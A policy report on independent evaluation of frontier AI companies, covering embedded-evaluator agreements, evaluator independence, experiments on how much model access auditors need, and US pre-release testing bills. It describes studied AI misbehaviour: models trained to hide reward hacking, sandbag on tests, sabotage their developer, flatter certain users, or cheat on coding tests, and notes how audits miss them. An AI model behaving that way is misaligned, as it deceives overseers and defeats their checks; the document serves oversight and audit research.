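Redaction weakened the report less than the limits on scope did. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI did limit verbatim quotations from the chains of thought to 30. The private version had more than 100, so readers have only METR's paraphrase for some of the evidence.

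### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including to its training processes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged the same. The agreements that followed vary widely.

Anthropic's first announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), gives the consulting firm Accenture a broad role in testing models and their safeguards. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) describes the arrangement for METR, which has the widest access and the most freedom to publish of the company's evaluators.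 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal workings during training. The other two have each published an account of the terms they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's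 own alignment tests, due to start in early December.

The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a term that a constituent would still need to ask about.

| Agreement | Scope | Veto over publication | Redaction | Delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | None over METR's conclusions | Anthropic can require some | – | None, but free use of models |
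| Anthropic and Accenture | Testing models and safeguards; alignment assessments | Narrower right to publish than METR has | – | – | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Subversion in training, tests and internal use; six staff for four months | None over unfavourable findings, but limits on using what employees say | Confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request one | – |
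| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a further test of monitoring, agreed in outline | METR publishes independently | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | None, by METR's standard policy |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request one | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
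| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Goodfire publishes as the work proceeds | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | – |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a company can give up its veto and still keep most of the evidence private. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 days of work, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

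METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have an estimate with a wide range and little means of judging it. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That right is valuable because without it, readers would not know that the published evidence was weaker than what was redacted.

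The limit on Transluce is more worrying. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found another unreleased model behaving like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

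Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI turned down. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz reports. The rule has a fair basis, because employees misremember things and a stray remark is poor evidence. But if an engineer told Apollo that the team had skipped a test to meet a deadline, and no document recorded the decision, OpenAI could keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the report's conclusions.

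Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thinks the Goodfire project looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make models safer, perhaps more directly than a public report would. But it isn't independent assessment, and OpenAI shouldn't get credit for it as such.

### The trade-secret defence

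Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

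In their defence, the companies say evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. The talks covered two precautions: company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. The second seems reasonable if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody would be well placed to compare them.

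Observers would do more harm, because few employees will volunteer doubts about their employer's safety tests while a colleague takes notes. OpenAI's staff already have reason to be careful after the reported firings over alleged leaks to evaluators.

Evaluators have ways to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Secrets could still leak. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

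A harder problem is that a company's secrets are often also safety evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Details of how a company trained a model may explain why the model cheats, but may also help a competitor build a better one. This is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, since publishing a training method could speed up the whole industry. But a company preparing to sell shares to the public would make the same argument for withholding an embarrassing finding, and outsiders can't see what was redacted.

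A better arrangement than full publication or full company control would limit redactions to named categories, set a date when they expire, and send the complete report to someone outside the company. OpenAI has accepted part of this by letting its board committee receive Transluce's full findings. The committee may be able to act on them, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. A public agency would be a better recipient, and SB 53's confidentiality rules offer a model for protecting the report's contents.

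### What counts as independent

While the companies negotiated, a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
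2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redaction has a time limit and covers only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators can count on continued funding.
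5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with staff.

These are good conditions, though the autumn agreements meet some better than others. OpenAI's choice of four organisations fits the condition on varied expertise, but Transluce says it has less access than an employee. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report, a broader right than the letter's list allows. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so it matters whether it also earns money by installing Anthropic's models for its clients.

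The Forum also publishes a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for evaluators to complete. METR has already used it, and Transluce plans to use it in its report on OpenAI.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are not independent enough. Many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and that has given heavily to work on AI risk. Some of the billionaires who fund the movement's charities have also invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies.

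Other critics point to personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

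People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's post by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then found gaps in the standard's wording in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

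Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know whether Anthropic holds a stake.

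Many of these gaps are easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years instead of the present day, require evaluators to step aside if they are discussing a job with the company, and ask donors about their investments in AI. METR seems willing to disclose such things, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report. Banning everyone with past ties would be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people who can read an agent's logs. The ties don't show that any particular finding was wrong.

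Dependence on access is harder to fix. The best evidence is a footnote to the Hugging Face report, in which METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies. The researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls they made during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour is admirable, but neither a disclosure form nor donations would remove the pressure they describe. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client, but it cannot do this work without a company's permission.

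Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank supervisor represents a government with power over the bank. Nothing in the published terms suggests that Anthropic would have to invite METR back if METR published something Anthropic hated.

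Outside testers found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents, and the company widened its monitoring. Evaluators without legal power can evidently change what a company does, at least when it is willing to listen, so Gyges goes too far in dismissing the whole arrangement.

A company can follow every rule on access and publication without changing its models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't much affect development decisions. A contract should therefore require the company to respond to the findings, as well as allow the evaluators to publish them.

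### The terms to ask for

Most people will never read an evaluator's technical report closely, but anyone can read the terms the evaluator worked under. Transluce published its main terms before starting work, which makes it hard for a company to argue that such terms are trade secrets. A shareholder or business customer could send the following questions to an AI company. A constituent could send them to a member of Congress who will question AI companies in 2027, or ask a state legislator to require companies to answer them.

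> Please publish your agreement with each outside evaluator, along with answers to these questions.
>
> 1. Who chose the evaluators and their questions, and which questions did you rule out? Can they judge your response to an incident?
> 2. Which models, records and employees can they reach, and for how long? If they ask for more access, who decides, and can they publish your refusals?
> 3. Can they speak to employees in private and use what they learn?
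> 4. Can they publish findings about models you use only internally?
> 5. What can you redact, when does the redaction expire, and how long can you delay a report? Can the evaluators say what kind of evidence you removed and whether it mattered?
> 6. Which public agency receives the unredacted report?
> 7. What money, computing power or other business do you give the evaluators? Have any of them worked for you or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed a job with you? Do you or a competitor own part of their organisation?
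> 8. Can you end their access because you dislike a finding?
> 9. Who at your company must respond to their findings, by what date, and will you publish the response?

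## Experiments on how much model access an auditor needs

A contract can grant an auditor "access" without providing what the auditor needs, because the word could mean an ordinary user's account, a recording of the model's internal activity, a copy of its weights, or a way to search its training data. Researchers have begun to compare what auditors can find with each of these. Their results support demanding access, but only if the demand specifies what the auditor is trying to find out.

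The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors published in 2024. Outside evaluators usually had only black-box access, which is poorly suited to finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An auditor who never types the trigger won't see the behaviour, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all.

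### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as one of three resources an auditor can run short of, along with data (the number of queries the auditor can put to the model) and computing power. If extra queries could make up for restricted access, an auditor could bargain with a reluctant company for more queries in place of fuller access.

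The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing job. For lie detection, they took replies that an existing dataset labels as honest or lies, trained the probe on some of them and tested it on the rest. They did this 64 times for each of many combinations of access, data and computing power, using the size of the probe to represent computing power.

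The experiments varied the probe's access to the model in steps. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw scores or probabilities behind that answer. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces the output, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. Further levels of access added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

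Two of the three auditing jobs were scored with a measure called AUROC. A lie-detecting probe gives every reply a suspicion score, and its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every lie above every honest reply gets 1.

**Fairness.** One task was to estimate how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from the other, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and measured the error in the probe's estimates. With a moderately large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is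 a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and four loan decisions are too few to estimate an approval rate well, however closely someone inspects the model.

**Falsified answers.** A dishonest developer might answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small models, choosing substitutes that reversed the prediction but looked plausible. When the probe received only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing power it had, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With all of these, the average was about 0.69, which is still weak detection.

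The last job, detecting lies, used four language models with publicly downloadable weights (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters). A user asked whether a statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly when it hadn't been. The probe didn't receive the instruction.

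Here the first visible hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

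The averages hide large differences between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A legal minimum based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral far too little access.

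The probes performed much worse on three kinds of lie they weren't trained on. In these tests, a model denied knowing something that a user wanted for a harmful purpose, changed its answer to a multiple-choice question under similar pressure, or misdescribed itself in a game. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the new kinds. On the changed answers, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made the hidden-layer probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, plausibly because they learned more about the training examples and less about lying.

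The probes may partly have detected traces of the instruction to deceive. This matters for alignment because a model that lies without being told to would have no such traces. The 0.67 is probably a better guide than the 0.99 to how well a probe like this would detect that model's lies, though neither figure comes from a model that lied uninstructed.

### What a legislator can conclude

A legislator can fairly conclude that an audit law shouldn't prescribe one level of access for every audit. A company has a reasonable case for refusing to open up its model to an auditor who only wants to measure a fairness gap, provided it allows enough queries. Its case is much weaker when the auditor needs to know whether the answers are genuine. In the experiment, even unlimited queries would have been useless for checking this if the auditor saw only final predictions.

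Writing "one hidden layer" into a statute would be a mistake. The fairness and falsification results come from tiny models with five input values. The lie-detection results come from real language models, but with short true-or-false questions and lies told on request. The probes also show only the minimum auditors can achieve, since a better method might get more from the same resources.

A high AUROC is also easy to misread. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. In 100,000 replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 lies but also flag 4,995 honest replies. An auditor could use those flags to decide what to read first, but they would not be enough evidence for a regulator to fine anyone.

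Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model's internal activity the probe received, but they didn't test access to the training data or the ability to retrain the model. Other experiments suggest that these can matter more.

### Games with planted faults

Nobody has a list of a real model's hidden faults, so it is hard to know whether an audit has worked. Researchers therefore test audits with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it.

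In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this when questioned. Three of the four teams of investigators found the hidden objective. Those three could use the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies through an API.

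This game doesn't prove that auditors need white-box access, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed even with full access. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reran the game with AI agents as the investigators, which allowed many attempts. An agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop their agents, which may have inflated the success rates.

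*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor with a more complicated result. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours among them, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

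An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write the openings of many different documents, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity improved results on some models and slightly worsened them on others. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

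Outputs alone can be enough to find a planted behaviour. In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. The agent had the model write the user's messages instead of its own. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent checked how it treated them. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been trained.

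These results don't really contradict the earlier game. The document-continuing tool worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, so it may have succeeded partly by getting the model to repeat its training material. If so, the training data was valuable in both experiments, and auditors might do better with the data itself than with a tool that extracts it indirectly. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was also a fairly weak investigator. A stronger one might make better use of white-box tools.

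Even to use the black-box tools, an auditor needs the company's cooperation, because the tools only work if the auditor can control how the model receives text. A company can withhold that control from ordinary customers, so an auditor with "API access" may not have it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic to run a game about a different problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Governments and companies test whether models could help with dangerous tasks such as building weapons, and a model that sandbags on these tests would seem safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models. Two had been trained to underperform. The other three had not, but they had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

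The investigators spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes to the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missed one that was sandbagging, and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. The probes did better than the black-box methods, but the distracting habits set off false alarms.

The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer did restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

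An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is can train a copy on a few correct answers and measure what it can do, without working out whether the original was sandbagging. The same access reveals much less about whether the model deceives its testers. Full performance may also be harder to restore in a model that started sandbagging on its own than in one deliberately trained to do it.

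Much of the difficulty seems to come from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on models that the company had trained to sabotage it but had not trained to hide the sabotage. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models, which is reassuring about overt saboteurs.

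### Three levels of access

Companies and evaluators need a way to describe the access they have agreed on. The European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

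| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, including versions without safety training; read its chain of thought; switch safety filters off | System prompt, outline of the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
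| AL2 (grey-box) | Train it on their own data; see word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Detailed test methods and settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change its internal activity; retrain it towards goals they define; inspect the safety filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

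The levels are useful terms for describing access, and it makes sense that they include time. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Twenty business days, or four weeks, gives evaluators time to fix a broken test and rerun it. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier companies today.

But the levels group together kinds of access that an auditor may need separately. AL2 includes the ability to train a model, which restored the sandbaggers' performance, but not access to the hidden layer that did most to expose lies. Charnock and colleagues count some views of internal activity as grey-box methods but leave them out of AL2, and full access to internal activity comes only with AL3. A law that simply required AL2 could therefore deny an auditor the most useful evidence in the lie-detection experiment, while one that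 required AL3 for everything would give a fairness auditor far more access than they could use.

Charnock and colleagues also say that the different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutable, while Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can substitute for one another. They disagree less than it seems, because whether more queries can replace deeper access depends on the question. More queries could replace access to hidden layers when the question was whether Mistral was lying, but they could not reveal a falsified answer from predictions alone and would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor with an obscure trigger. A company that offers more queries in place of access should have to show that they are an adequate substitute for the question being audited.

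Auditors can also benefit from access to the materials used to deploy a model, not just its internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access, including white-box access. Another response is to make the test harder to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average score on a measure of how hard the audits were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models didn't cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic tests, but a clean result from such a test is easier to believe.

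### Theft, privacy and trade secrets

Companies object that deeper access could let someone steal a model, expose private information or learn trade secrets. Theft is a real risk even with much less than white-box access. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the word probabilities it returned. With enough internal data, an attacker might reconstruct part of the model.

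Auditors seldom need their own copy of a model's weights. They can request the model's internal activity or start a training run through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. They can also work at the company's offices, as embedded evaluators do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends this partly because it offers deeper access under stronger security. Companies can also issue temporary accounts, log everything the auditor does and require a confidentiality agreement. Some risk remains, but ordinary customers can already use an API to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data, and the company knows far less about most of them than about an auditor.

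The privacy objection is strongest for training data and records of real conversations, which may contain personal details. A supervised search tool that returns short extracts would expose much less than a copy of the data. The objection is weak when an auditor wants to record a model's internal activity in response to prompts the auditor wrote.

Trade secrets, which evaluators could carry to competitors, are harder to protect. Asking for less information would partly solve this. In the lie-detection experiment, Goyal and colleagues averaged a hidden layer's activity over each reply and gave the probe only a compressed version of 256 numbers. A company could calculate those numbers itself and hand them over without revealing much about how it built the model.

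A company that gives an auditor only a summary could falsify it. Goyal and colleagues point out that a developer can change a final answer far more easily than it can fake many layers of consistent activity, so an auditor who receives less data has to trust the company more. An auditor who accepts a summary should therefore run the calculation behind it on the company's servers, or at least watch it run.

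A more ambitious solution is to use a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read. In August 2026 Google DeepMind described a trial in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute took turns testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

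Hiding the prompts is as important as hiding the weights. A company that knows an auditor's questions can train its next model to answer them well, which makes the test much less useful. An enclave that also certified which model produced each answer would help with the falsification problem.

The trial doesn't yet show that enclaves can replace other kinds of deep access. It used a small model, and the evaluators ran a black-box test, using prompts and responses. Charnock and colleagues warned in January 2026 that such tools probably had to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone could rely on them at scale. Still, a company that wants to refuse a prompt-based test on security grounds should now have to explain why an enclave wouldn't work.

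### Asking for what the question needs

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure the access companies have promised produces useful results. The auditing games give good examples of why its title is right. One of the AuditBench models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A white-box tool gave the agent a strong clue by picking up internal activity related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating. In the sandbagging game, investigators with access to internal activity wrongly flagged three models as sandbagging.

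An auditor should therefore have to show that a method works before relying on it. AuditBench's models are free to download, so auditors can practise without any company's permission. A better test would use versions of the company's own model, some with planted faults and some without, but only the company can make these. Making them would add to the cost of an audit, but several auditors could use the same few models.

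The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, includes audit requirements for frontier AI companies. It will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. A constituent could send the following to a legislator who is working on a successor or on a state bill:

> Please make any AI audit law base the auditor's access on the questions the audit is meant to answer. Before an audit begins, the auditor should list its questions and the model access, number of queries, computing power and time it needs for each. The company should provide these, or explain its refusal in writing to the agency in charge and show that any substitute would work. To measure a pattern in a model's answers, such as unequal treatment of two groups, the auditor should have enough queries to reach a stated margin of error. To investigate whether a model lies, hides its abilities or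 pursues aims its developer did not intend, the auditor should also be able to record the model's internal activity, train a copy of it and search its training data, and should have at least 20 business days. The auditor should be able to confirm that the answers come from the model under audit. The company may keep its weights and data on its own servers or in a secure enclave. The auditor should first test its methods on models with and without planted faults, and publish how many faults it found and how many false alarms it raised. The report should state what the auditor asked for and did not receive, and which conclusions this weakens.

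Someone who buys AI tools for an employer can't impose most of this. But when a supplier advertises that outsiders have audited its model, the buyer can ask what the supplier refused to give the auditors and how often the auditors' methods raise false alarms.

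## Laws that would require safety tests before release

No US federal law requires companies to test AI models before releasing them. Executive Order 14409 set up a scheme in which companies can volunteer their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Members of both parties have proposed making tests compulsory. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter urging the Senate to require testing, with signatories as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026).

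A law that requires safety tests can require capability tests, alignment tests or both. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network or give expert help with a pathogen, when someone tries hard to make it. An alignment test measures whether a model tends to misbehave when it has the chance, such as by lying about whether it finished a task. A model that is able to hack a bank might never try to unprompted, while a much weaker model might cheat constantly but do little damage. If a law requires only one kind of test, the company can decide whether to run the other.

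### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must set risk thresholds, assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and review the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The company designs the tests and makes the decision, subject to minimum requirements from a new under secretary of commerce. It must publish the results by the day of release, but the act sets no waiting period in which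 others could object.

A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. The assessor judges whether the company's precautions are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and reports at least every six months. Because the reporting deadlines aren't tied to releases, a company could release a model the day after one report and wait months for the next. The bill partly addresses this by giving assessors seven days to tell the government if they conclude that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding, and by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time.

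Oddly, precautions count as "adequate" if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either well, and a company that expects its model to cure several diseases could use the comparison to justify a considerable chance of disaster.

If the assessor finds a serious weakness, it recommends a fix. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A company that fails to respond faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't directly penalise a company that responds on time but does too little, though the under secretary's rules could make some fixes compulsory.

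The strongest power is for emergencies. An assessor who finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), provisional orders last 45 days and final orders, which the secretary can renew, last 90 days. How often a secretary could use this power depends on how the bill's loose definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is interpreted. A catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a secretary could argue that one is "present" in any model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The company's lawyers would reply that "imminent" must require something more than a catastrophic risk.

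*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it a visibility bill "with a big stick attached". This seems right, but enforcement that depends on assessors would take time to start. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. The bill would also override some state law, so a Californian who supports it should ask what would remain of SB 53.

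### The bill the Senate blocked

On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Any one senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate has therefore never voted on the bill's merits. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner intends to keep trying. He will have to reintroduce the bill if the outgoing Congress doesn't act.

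The bill, which didn't yet have a number when Cruz blocked it, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Access doesn't guarantee testing, however, and Roll Call mentions neither a required set of tests nor a power to stop a release if the board objects to what it finds.

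Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws. The concern about concentrated authority deserves more attention than the bill's supporters may want to give it, because the board would be part of a department that answers to the president.

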